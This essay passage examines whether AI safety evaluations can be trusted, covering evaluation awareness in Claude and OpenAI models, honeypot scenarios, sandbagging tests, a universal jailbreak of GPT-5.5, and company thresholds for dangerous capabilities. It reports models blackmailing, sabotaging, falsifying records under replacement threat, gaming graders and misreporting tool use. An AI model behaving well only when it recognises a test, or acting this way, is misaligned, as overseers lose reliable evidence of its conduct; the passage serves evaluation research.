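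Those previous versions also count against contamination as the main explanation. In October they nearly tied on the index, and both averaged 65% on Epoch AI's work tasks. If leaked answers had long been inflating OpenAI's index scores, its October model should already have fallen behind on those tasks. It is still possible that a leak began with the newest version, or that Claude really improved in ways the index is too coarse to show. Fresh tasks in the format of the index's own benchmarks would help distinguish these explanations. If GPT-6.2 Astra lost many more points on them than Claude Fable 5.2, leaked answers would become the more likely cause. If both kept their scores, the models probably have different strengths.

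## Behaviour tests that resemble the developer's own training exercises

A test can lose its independence from training even if none of its questions or answers leaked. The risk is greatest in behaviour tests, because a company that writes exercises to train good behaviour may then write similar ones to check whether the training worked.

### When the exercise and the test share a recipe

Many behaviour tests are honeypots, invented scenarios that give a model a chance to do something wrong and suggest that nobody will notice. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes one in which a company will replace the model with another AI unless quarterly revenue reaches $12 million. Recorded revenue is $11.8 million, staff urge the model to do whatever it takes, and nobody will audit changes to the records during an upcoming maintenance window.

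Suppose a company writes 10,000 scenarios of this kind and trains its model on responses that leave the records alone. It then writes 100 new scenarios in the same way as a test, and the model behaves well in all of them. The model may have learned not to falsify records, or it may have learned only to behave well when a prompt combines a threat of replacement, a gap in the auditing and many suggestive emails. The model would get a perfect score either way, and the company would notice the difference only when a real customer asked for something dishonest in a prompt with none of those features.

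None of the 100 test scenarios was in the training data, so this differs from the contamination of SWE-bench Verified, and the usual checks for leaked answers would find nothing. Training exercises that resemble the test also undermine a behaviour test more than a coding test. A model that recognises a behaviour test only has to refrain from something it might do elsewhere, whereas recognising a coding test doesn't remove the need to write working code.

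Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness", and it can distort a model's score. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of the scenarios it takes for real and in none that it recognises as tests. If it recognises 20% of the scenarios, its reported rate of misbehaviour is 0.8 × 5%, or 4%. If more training raises recognition to 80%, the reported rate falls to 1%, and the company would report a fourfold improvement even though the model would treat its users as before.

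### The dispute over Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and the model's test results looked excellent. One group of tests gave it chances to blackmail an executive, sabotage a rival AI's research or frame someone for a crime. Earlier Claude models regularly did such things, but Sonnet 4.5 acted deceptively only twice in about 52,000 attempts.

The model also often wrote that it was in a test. It did so more than 80% of the time on a set of 100 honeypots, and it misbehaved in none of them. Anthropic disclosed that these scenarios came from "a distribution very similar to ones we used in training".

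A tester could discard the runs in which the model mentions a test, but that would leave fewer than 20 of the 100. Even if the model misbehaved in none of 20 runs, the tester could conclude with 95% confidence only that its true rate of misbehaviour is below about 14%. The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of these scenarios, so the remaining runs couldn't show that the new model was better. A model may also recognise a test without writing anything about it.

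Anthropic's researchers therefore tried to suppress this recognition. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, called activations. The researchers recorded the activations for pairs of sentences, such as one announcing a fictional scenario and one announcing a real scenario, and subtracted one list from the other. The difference is a direction in the model's activations that seems to represent "this is made up". They found more directions with a tool that separates activations into recognisable features, including one for fake or suspicious content. They then shifted the activations in the opposite directions while the model took the tests.

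| Test | Runs in which the model mentioned a test | Misbehaviour, normal model | Highest misbehaviour with recognition suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 honeypots | Over 80% | 0% | 8–9% |
| 50 research sabotage scenarios | 100% | 0% | A few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

The rows support different conclusions. On the honeypots, 9% and Sonnet 4's 11% are too close to tell apart with 100 scenarios, so recognising the test could explain most of the apparent improvement. But 8–9% was the highest result among fourteen directions, most of which gave 5% or less, and picking the highest probably overstates the effect. On research sabotage, Sonnet 4 misbehaved in over 40% of cases, so most of the improvement remained. The financial crimes test is the best evidence in the model's favour, because the model behaved well there while seldom mentioning a test.

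Pushing the model's activity in ten random directions produced no misbehaviour on the honeypots, so the effect wasn't simply a result of disturbing the model. Anthropic couldn't rule out that some of its own directions mixed recognition of tests with something closer to ethics. In one scenario, the normal model refused to delete evidence of its own misconduct and didn't mention a test, but it deleted the files when the researchers suppressed one of these directions. This suggests that unspoken recognition of the test had contributed to the refusal, though the suppression may also have impaired the model's reasoning.

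Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reported the concern that the model might only be pretending to be aligned. Anthropic suggested a more benign explanation, that recognising a test may simply remind a model of its principles. With this recognition suppressed, most of the model's failures involved following harmful instructions, and it showed little sign of pursuing its own aims. Even if Anthropic's explanation is right, the tests could make the model look safer than it is, as the company acknowledged.

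Alexa Pan and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, argued that training on scenarios like the tests had helped cause the awareness. They said a company should train this way only if it can show that most of the resulting improvement is genuine. Anthropic also suspected that the awareness was related to its expanded training on behaviours broadly like those in its tests.

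The main disagreement was therefore over how much evidence was left. Anthropic still considered the model highly safe, because early use by staff and outside partners had produced no surprises and the model had shown no awareness of being tested in many of the less obvious scenarios. Early use is good evidence about common faults, but weak evidence about how a model would act if it were about to be replaced and had found a way to prevent it.

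Anthropic didn't publish full results from the blackmail, murder and framing scenarios for its next model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Willison quotes the company's explanation that the model recognised all three scenarios and that it did not trust the results to represent real extreme situations. Because Anthropic gave a reason, readers don't have to treat the omission as a hidden failure, but they still learn nothing about how Haiku 4.5 would behave in such a situation.

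### Awareness that the exercises didn't cause

Removing look-alike exercises did not solve the problem in Claude Opus 4.5, which suggests they are not the only cause. Anthropic trained the model on no scenarios resembling honeypots. An early version mentioned tests less often than Sonnet 4.5, but the rate rose during training and ended at a similar level. Anthropic suspects the rise came from training the model to think about the motives behind a request, since one possible motive is to test the model.

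Removing the exercises also seems to have made the model's behaviour depend less on whether it recognised a test. When Anthropic suppressed that recognition in Opus 4.5, misbehaviour rose only slightly on the blackmail test and not at all on research sabotage or framing someone for a crime. The company judged that awareness affected this model's behaviour noticeably less than Sonnet 4.5's. The two experiments used somewhat different directions and tests, and other parts of the training had also changed, so they can't show how much of the difference came from removing the exercises.

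Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, found awareness of being tested even earlier in training. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a non-profit that tests models for deception, jointly produced the post. It uses "metagaming" to mean reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor the model when the scenario doesn't supply that information. The study covered a stretch of training that OpenAI used to make o3 more capable, before any safety training. Over that stretch, the share of behaviour-test runs in which the model said its alignment was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no such scenarios.

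Ordinary training can reward metagaming, because a model that works out what the hidden checks in a programming exercise look for is more likely to pass them. Longer reasoning doesn't fully explain the increase in metagaming, which rose steadily in one scenario while the reasoning stayed about the same length.

Later safety training didn't reliably remove metagaming. In a scenario where a model may falsely claim to have finished an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3% of runs by the time of release. In a scenario about falsifying a log, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% and misbehaviour from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet say whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had stopped writing down its thoughts about the graders.

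In many scenarios, o3 metagamed often and still misbehaved, so recognising a test doesn't by itself produce a good score. Sometimes a model correctly recognises that its alignment is being tested but wrongly concludes that the test rewards following instructions whatever the consequences. Training exercises that resemble a developer's test undermine it more than general test awareness does, because the model also learns from them which answer the test rewards.

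Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research also separated the two cases in a talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*. As he understood it, Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested came mostly from training for good behaviour, while the signs of it in OpenAI's models probably came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever scores well. Another talk, *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, reports that training o3 and o4-mini specifically against scheming, or secretly working against their instructions, cut it thirtyfold, while the models' awareness of their situation rose.

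Pan and Greenblatt therefore had a good case against relying on Sonnet 4.5's honeypot scores. The results from o3 and Opus 4.5 show only that removing the look-alike exercises isn't enough to make a model unaware of tests.

### Teaching Claude Why

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's experiments on how much it helps to train a model on examples that resemble the tests. The researchers trained copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples and gave each copy three honeypot tests, on blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. The copy without this extra training misbehaved 22% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4's initial training on text ended before Anthropic published its blackmail scenario, so the model couldn't have learned about the scenario from that text.

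The first set paired about 10,000 scenarios much like the tests with responses in which the model resisted the temptation. For the second, the researchers added instructions that led the model to explain its ethical reasoning, then removed the instructions before training on the responses. In the last set, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice, with no temptation for the model itself. Kutasov and colleagues measured the sets in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

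| Added training examples | Amount | Misbehaviour on the three honeypot tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, good behaviour | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, good behaviour with reasons | About 30 million tokens | 3% |
| The same, larger set | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users with a dilemma | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The last two copies are equally good by these scores. Kutasov and colleagues also gave the copies a separate audit. Another AI model played the users and tools in a wide range of situations, and a grader scored the conversations. Training on test-like scenarios did not reduce misbehaviour in the audit, and the copy trained on advice did best. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that test-like training is risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer.

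The gap between the two measurements shows how much independence the honeypot tests had lost. Before the training, a low honeypot score was some evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. In a hypothetical example, 95% of well-behaved models and 20% of badly behaved ones pass such a test. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 4.75 and lowers the probability of bad behaviour from 20% to 5%. If training on similar tests lets 90% of badly behaved models pass, the ratio drops to 1.06 and a pass lowers the probability only to about 19%. The questions and scoring rules would be the same in both cases, so inspecting the test would not reveal the loss.

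Part of the gap may also arise because the audit covers many faults. Training against blackmail might not reduce flattery, even if the model really learned not to blackmail. But the advice examples did improve the audit score.

Anthropic wrote both the honeypots and the audit, so the experiment measures the effect of overlap between training and testing but can't show whether outsiders write better tests. A company can build a separate test itself if its training exercises don't overlap with the test. Keeping the two separate gets harder over time, because researchers who try many training sets and keep those with the best scores gradually fit the model to the test, even if they never train on it.

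The results also bear on the dispute over Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 were the only models on sale that Anthropic had trained on these test-like scenarios. Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero, but Kutasov and colleagues report that it misbehaves far more often than Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. Anthropic's later training methods include documents about the principles it wants Claude to follow and stories about AIs that behave well. In one experiment, training on a large set of these cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail.

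### Tests built from real conversations

A model has little reason to suspect a test if the prompt came from a real user. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI builds tests from such prompts. Its researchers take conversations that users had with an earlier model, remove identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message and let the new model write the next reply. An AI grader counts the bad replies to forecast how often the new model will misbehave after release. The researchers later check the forecast against real use.

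The new model suspected a test about as rarely in these replays as in real use, and far less often than in traditional tests. In 13 cases, a kind of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common from one model to the next. The replays correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of those cases, compared with 7 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts.

For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better on average than the simpler method of assuming that nothing would change from the previous model. The worst error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web search tool to do sums but presents this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2. Most of their largest errors arose because the replay didn't accurately reproduce the model's tools and surroundings.

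Replays also miss rare disasters. If a model does something terrible once in a million conversations, a sample of 100,000 has about a 10% chance of containing at least one case, but a billion conversations would contain about a thousand. OpenAI's *Deployment Simulation* recommends traditional tests for severe risks that seldom occur. Honeypots imitate these situations, so real conversations can't replace them where a model's awareness of being tested most weakens the evidence.

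Anthropic has built a smaller test of this kind for flattery. It collected conversations that users had sent in as feedback, in which earlier Claude models had endorsed beliefs disconnected from reality. It then had Opus 4.5 respond at 260 points in those conversations. The company warned that an improvement might apply only to contexts like these.

Outsiders can seldom run such tests because users' conversations are private. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, instead used WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations that users agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. They replayed about 100,000 of these conversations with five OpenAI models. For three of the models, the resulting rates of misbehaviour were on average within about a factor of three of the real rates, even though the conversations were two to three years old.

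WildChat works much worse as a substitute for agents. In the six categories most relevant to agents, such as misreporting completed work or lying about tools, the errors were about 37 times larger than in the other categories. Most WildChat conversations are short and involve no tools. WildChat is also public, so a developer could train on it and bring back the overlap the method is meant to avoid.

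Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank models from several companies. For 11 models, their ranking almost perfectly matched the one from Petri, the public version of Anthropic's automated audit. The researchers are unsure why. Everyday conversations may reveal something about behaviour under extreme pressure, or Petri's overall score may mostly reflect everyday faults such as invented facts. If the second explanation is right, a good Petri score is weaker evidence than it seems that a model will not resort to blackmail or sabotage.

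### Whether an outside author helps

Two outside organisations tested Sonnet 4.5 before its release, and it recognised their scenarios as tests too. According to the findings Anthropic reproduced, the model mentioned being in a test in 16.6% of the AI Security Institute's runs, compared with 3.5% for Sonnet 4. It unambiguously referred to a test in 58% of Apollo Research's runs, up from 22% for Claude Opus 4.1. Apollo found less strategic deception in Sonnet 4.5 than in other models but couldn't rule out that awareness of being tested was part of the reason.

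The Institute's scenarios built on an early version of Anthropic's auditing tool and on its blackmail scenario, so they weren't entirely separate from the developer's own tests. Models also have some information about outside testers. In five of the scenarios that Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied, OpenAI's o3 used the word "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI", apparently as a name for almost anything to do with safety testing.

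An outside author helps to the extent that the model recognises fewer of the scenarios or can't tell what they reward. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of the situations it believes to be real and in no others. If it recognises 90% of the developer's scenarios, 200 of them will produce about one case of misbehaviour. If it recognises only half of an outsider's, 200 will produce about five. But if it also recognises 90% of the outsider's, both tests will miss most of the misbehaviour for the same reason, and their agreement will prove little.

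A model that recognises an unfamiliar test may still guess wrongly about what the tester wants, as o3 sometimes did. This gives outside testers an advantage over a developer whose training exercises have taught the model the right answer. The advantage is smaller when the right answer is obvious, such as when a scenario gives the model a chance to blackmail someone.

An outsider needs more than a model's final answers to judge how much its recognition of a test affected the result. Anthropic itself couldn't tell how far awareness had affected its comparisons with other companies' models, because it generally couldn't see their reasoning. Seeing the reasoning isn't enough either, because how often a model mentions a test is a poor guide to what it can recognise. The Institute found that Sonnet 4.5 mentioned tests far more often than earlier models but was no better at telling them from real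 use when asked directly. Different measures can also give conflicting results. *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card* reports that Anthropic found more stated awareness in that model, released in May 2026, than in its other recent models, while Petri showed the opposite.

Examining a model's internal activity can reveal that it recognises a test even when it doesn't say so, but companies rarely give outsiders the access this requires. The method is also still crude. On two of the tests for Opus 4.5, pushing the activity in random directions sometimes changed the scores as much as suppressing recognition did, and Anthropic had to decide how hard to push. An outsider who relied on the developer's choice of directions and strengths would be repeating the developer's own check of the test.

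Outside scenarios also lose their advantage if the developer sees them, because it can then write similar training exercises for the next model. The no-logging guarantee that the AI Security Institute asks for prevents this only if the scenarios also stay unpublished.

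## Dangerous-capability tests run by AI companies

A model passes a dangerous-capability evaluation by failing its tasks, whereas it passes a behaviour test by refraining from something harmful. If the model can't complete the hacking exercises or plan the laboratory work, the company infers that it couldn't give an attacker serious help either. But a model can fail these tasks for many reasons, most of which have nothing to do with how safe it is.

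### The premises of a rule-out claim

A company that infers a rule-out claim from a low score relies on five premises:

1. The tasks stand for the threat, so a model that fails them couldn't help with the real thing.
2. The model tried its best.
3. The testers' elicitation matched what a capable attacker would manage.
4. The company set the pass mark before it saw the score.
5. The tested checkpoint, a saved version of the model from a particular moment in its training, is the one people use.

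The argument needs all five premises to be true. If each independently has a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is only 59%. If any premise is false, the low score does little to show that the model is safe, though a false premise doesn't mean the model is dangerous.

A test task represents a threat best if it is a step every attacker must complete and is no harder than the real step. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from an association of AI companies, describes how reviewers can check whether tasks represent the threat. Questions about pathogens may measure only general knowledge of microbiology, and capture-the-flag exercises may measure only skill at puzzles. A model's failure is weaker evidence of safety if the tasks demand more than the threat does. If a hacking test requires the model to discover an unknown flaw, but most gangs get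 in with a stolen password, the model could fail every exercise and still be useful to a gang.

A model may refuse a task or "sandbag", which means deliberately doing worse than it could. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a sandbagging test by Apollo Research. Apollo led GPT-5.5 to believe that high scores might cause OpenAI to remove the knowledge from the model or block its release. The model still scored 100% on two versions of a question test and 99.6% on a related task. But it showed moderate or stronger signs of recognising an alignment test in 52% of these runs and in none of the comparison runs, so it might still sandbag in a similar test that it doesn't recognise. A developer can also weaken the evidence that a model tried its best by testing only a version that refuses dangerous requests, or by reading too few transcripts to notice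 half-hearted attempts.

A test can understate a model's capabilities if its token budget is too small. In the AI Security Institute's simulated network attacks, performance improved by up to 59% when the budget rose from 10 million to 100 million tokens, and it was still rising at the highest budget. OpenAI cites this result and recommends that testers describe a score that is still rising in this way as a lower bound. It also found that GPT-5.5 did better in long attacks when the harness condensed earlier work to help the model keep track of it, a feature that a company could leave out while running the same exercises.

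Companies can change their thresholds between reports. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes since the previous report. A company may have a good reason to change a threshold, such as the old one being vague, but readers also need to know whether a model that stayed below the new threshold would have stayed below the old one.

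Outside testers often work on a version that the company later changes. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that compares AI companies' safety practices, reports that the AI Security Institute tested an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5's outside testers received both early checkpoints and candidates for the final release. Further training can make a model more capable, so the released model may succeed where an early checkpoint failed. Anthropic sensibly tried to reproduce the outsiders' first findings on both the snapshots and the final version. Even an unchanged model can become more dangerous after release if someone builds a better harness for it.

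### Zero successes in 100 attempts

Suppose the company in the hospital example gives its model 100 attempts at a complete attack, and every attempt fails. By the 3/*n* rule, the company can be 95% confident that the success rate is at most about 3%.

A rate that low can still be dangerous. If the true rate is 0.5%, the model has a 61% chance of failing all 100 attempts. An attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once, unless the hospital shuts the attacker out after the first failures. If each attempt costs $50, a success costs $10,000 on average, which a criminal gang can afford. For this reason, OpenAI recommends that testers consider the expected cost of a success.

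The bound also depends on what the 100 attempts were.

| What the company did | What zero successes show, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| Made 100 independent attempts at one attack, with the model trying each time | The success rate in this setup is at most 3% |
| Made 100 attempts, but the model refused 60 | The success rate when it tries is at most 7% |
| Ran 10 different attacks 10 times each, where the model can either always or never do a given attack | It can do at most 26% of such attacks |
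| Made no attempts with a stronger harness | Nothing about the stronger harness |
| Made no attempts with a later checkpoint | Nothing about the later checkpoint |

The company learns a lot about an attack by repeating it but little about other attacks, so the bound is much looser for the ten different attacks.

The company needs another assumption to draw any conclusion about a stronger harness. Suppose the stronger harness raises the model's success rate on easier exercises from 40% to 60%. The odds of success go from 2:3 to 3:2, so the harness multiplies them by 2.25. If it did the same for the complete attack, the upper bound would rise from 3% to about 6.5%. But the multiplier may be much larger on long attacks. If the weak harness can't keep a record of the work for more than an hour and the attack takes five, every attempt will fail however capable the model is. The odds with the weak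 harness are then zero, and multiplying them by 2.25 still gives zero, even if the model could succeed with a better harness.

Deeper access to a model can help testers measure rare successes. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that testers get less noisy estimates if they can see the probabilities a model assigns to its possible next words. They can then calculate how likely the model is to give a short answer, such as a single step in a recipe, even if that answer never appears in 100 attempts. This doesn't work as well for a long attack, because the model can carry it out in many different ways.

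### Biology: one threshold reached, another ruled out

Anthropic releases its strongest models in two forms. Claude Fable is for general use, while Claude Mythos is the same model with looser safeguards for vetted users. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic concluded that the model had reached CB-1, the first of the company's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon.

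The company judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model had not reached CB-2, the threshold for replacing the experts whose scarcity limits the development of novel weapons. It kept the biological safeguards it had used for Claude Fable 5. In the same card, the company admits that one danger is present and claims to rule out a worse one.

Anthropic's tests of the next version, Claude Mythos 5.2, show the kind of evidence behind such a claim. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from an exercise in the company's own Responsible Scaling Policy evaluations. One scenario involved bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and the other involved rare earths, with 16 participants using the model in each. Graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants,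 27 said they could not have completed the task within 16 hours without the model.

These results suggest that the model helps a great deal, but others suggest the opposite. No report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model cited literature that was only superficially relevant and overestimated the novelty of its small variations on existing work. Anthropic again decided that the model was below CB-2.

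Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews each of these cards at length, agrees with the decision but asks what higher number would have changed it. People outside the company can't tell how close the model came unless they know whether the limit for feasibility was, say, 4 or 9. Participants also reported serious operational problems, which Anthropic attributes to particular products and tools, not necessarily to the model. A determined attacker might fix those problems, so the scores may understate what the model could contribute.

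The figures for working days and the participants' statements also depend on people's guesses about what would have happened without the model. A human uplift study can measure this directly by giving one group access to the model and withholding it from another. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts who had run such studies. Of the 16 studies they discussed, 15 were randomised trials with a comparison group, and the median size was 110 participants.

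Even in a randomised study, the developer may update the model halfway through, and members of the comparison group may use other AI tools. The participants may also be less skilled with AI than real attackers will be a year later. Paskov and colleagues found that published studies often leave out important details of their methods, sometimes for safety reasons, and they cite one of Anthropic's studies as an example. Without those details, readers can't check whether a study reflects the real threat.

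### Cyberattack: reporting a danger and relying on safeguards

When Anthropic launched its previous models in June 2026, it didn't try to rule out dangerous hacking ability. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned that, without safeguards, people could misuse Fable 5's abilities in areas such as cybersecurity to cause serious damage. The company therefore sent questions on some topics to a weaker model, in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

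This admission was only partly against Anthropic's interest. The safeguards inconvenienced customers, and the company conceded that they would sometimes block harmless requests. But in the same announcement, it advertised Mythos 5 as having the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model, which is attractive to anyone who defends a network. In September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 did at least as well as Mythos 5 on the company's internal cyber tests, and substantially better than Claude Opus 5 on almost all the tests in the card.

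After a company concedes that a model is capable of harm, its safety claim depends on whether the safeguards work. Testers then act as attackers, and the company again infers safety from failure, this time the testers' failure to get past the safeguards. Anthropic reported that it had found no evidence of a "critical severity" method of bypassing the safeguards of Fable 5.1. How strongly that result supports the safety claim depends on how hard skilled people tried to find such a method.

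According to OpenAI, experts at the AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a single pattern of attack that got the model to give forbidden answers across the malicious cyber queries OpenAI had supplied. They used Codex to build a harness that kept the pattern in place from one step to the next, so it also worked when the model acted as an agent. The Institute supplied the method of attack, and its use of OpenAI's queries did little to weaken the evidence, because the test was whether anyone could get the model to answer them.

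Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that the AI Security Institute did not get to test Mythos 5.1 before its release, the first time this had happened with an Anthropic model. At launch, the public therefore had the company's cyber results but none from the Institute to compare them with. Mowshowitz records that the card for Mythos 5.2 does include the Institute's testing.

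A government test also helps the public only to the extent that someone publishes the results. The AI Security Institute and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) both tested GPT-5's safeguards and its cyber, biological and chemical capabilities. But according to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI had the final say over what its system card included about outside tests.

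### Automated AI research: how fast is too fast

AI companies also test whether their models could automate AI research. The concern is that models that help build their successors could improve faster than people can make them safe. Outsiders have examined one company's evidence on this risk in unusual detail.

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. Its evidence included a survey of employees who used its models. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reviewed the argument and found the evidence inadequate. The survey was small, the answer options were too coarse, and earlier METR research had shown that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR (2026) also pointed out that Anthropic had overlooked the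 possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on other evidence, including its own tests of the model. With only Anthropic's report, it would probably have disagreed. Someone who compared only the two conclusions might think METR had confirmed Anthropic's survey, even though METR found the survey nearly worthless.

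By August, Anthropic had a new threshold for this risk. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes its two conditions. Overall progress must be at, or about to reach, twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that the cause is AI automating the research rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

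The public version of the August report said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR read, was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and described it as more likely too high than too low, but also said a speedup of more than 2 was plausible.

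METR then made its own estimates during eleven weeks of work inside the company. Most of the figures below come from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), and the figure of 1.97 comes from Brinsa.

| Source of the estimate | Speed compared with the past |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, public report | Below 2 |
| Anthropic, private report | Just below 2, possibly above |
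| METR, from one indicator in the private report | 1.97 |
| METR, from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, the same index with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, with models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR, overall judgment | About 2, but 1.3 or 3 would be no surprise |

METR compared progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025. Its overall judgment covers only well-specified tasks, which excludes much of what researchers do. The drop to 1.4 may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

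An analyst could defensibly put the speed on either side of the threshold, because 2 falls within both the 95% interval and the range of estimates from different choices of analysis. There are defensible calculations for both 1.4, which a company might announce, and 2.9, which a critic might cite. Brinsa reports METR's suggestion that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". That is fair, since the difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty.

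Whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold also depends on how the threshold's wording is interpreted. METR guesses that AI causes perhaps 80% of the acceleration, but calls this judgment substantially uncertain. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7 times the old rate (80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72), or anywhere from 1.4 to 2.4 times across METR's 95% interval for the overall speed. If the threshold requires AI alone to double the speed, the central estimate of 1.7 is below it, but the range includes it. If AI only has to be the main cause of a doubling, the central estimate is 1.9, which is almost at the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, reads the policy the second way and thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

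Companies also set very different thresholds for this danger. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, quote one from OpenAI that is met when a new generation of model takes a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and that pace lasts for several months. A company that doubled its speed would reach Anthropic's threshold but remain far below OpenAI's. Neither figure is obviously right, but a reader told only that a company is "below its threshold" could badly misjudge how fast it is progressing.

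In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of July 15 had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. These findings are compatible because the threshold is an early warning, which should come before the danger does. Cotra reports that in the same week Anthropic wrote in an S-1, the document a US company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Companies have a strong legal reason not to understate risks to investors, which may explain some of the difference from Anthropic's wording in August, though its models had also improved since then.

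When Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November, it decided that the model didn't meet the threshold. Mowshowitz had accepted the company's decision on biology but objected to this one because METR's estimate had come out only days before.

The public can't settle the dispute from the published evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, explaining that it might help other developers move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgment, much as they previously relied on Anthropic's. They have better reason to trust METR, because it doesn't sell models and took no payment for the work, although Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models. But METR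 also reports that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, and other experts can't examine that evidence to interpret it themselves.

Two weeks later, METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

### Testing the model and reviewing the method

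METR tested Opus 4.6 on tasks of METR's own, whereas its examination of Anthropic's survey was a review of the company's method. System cards can describe either as an outside assessment, but testing a model and reviewing a method catch different mistakes.

The Frontier Model Forum calls a test that outsiders run with their own methods a "robustness" assessment. It uses "confirmation" for three ways of checking the developer's work. In a replication, the outsider runs the developer's test again. In a methodology review, the outsider examines whether the test measures what it should, without running it. In a holistic review, the outsider checks the argument from the results to the conclusion for hidden assumptions and for cases where a company treats missing evidence of danger as evidence of safety.

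For the rule-out argument, a methodology review can assess whether the tasks represent the threat and whether the planned elicitation is strong enough. It can't show what the model would do with a better harness. The Forum acknowledges that such a review also can't catch errors that emerge only when the test runs. A replication can catch some of those errors, but it repeats any flaw in the design. Only a test with a new design has much chance of revealing a route to harm that the developer never considered.

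OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes a case in which reviewing an experiment was more practical than repeating it. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and alter, it trained copies to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. It wanted to know whether an attacker could use the same approach to bring the model to the "High" threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Few outsiders have the computing power and expertise to repeat the experiment, so OpenAI asked for outside reviews of its method instead.

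Over several weeks, the outside reviewers saw records of the model's attempts and details of the training, and recommended changes. OpenAI adopted some of these in its final experiment and published its reasons for rejecting others. This is much better than asking experts to endorse a finished report, because their advice could strengthen the elicitation before the result was final. But OpenAI still trained the copies, ran the tests and reported the scores, so the reviewers had no result of their own to compare with OpenAI's.

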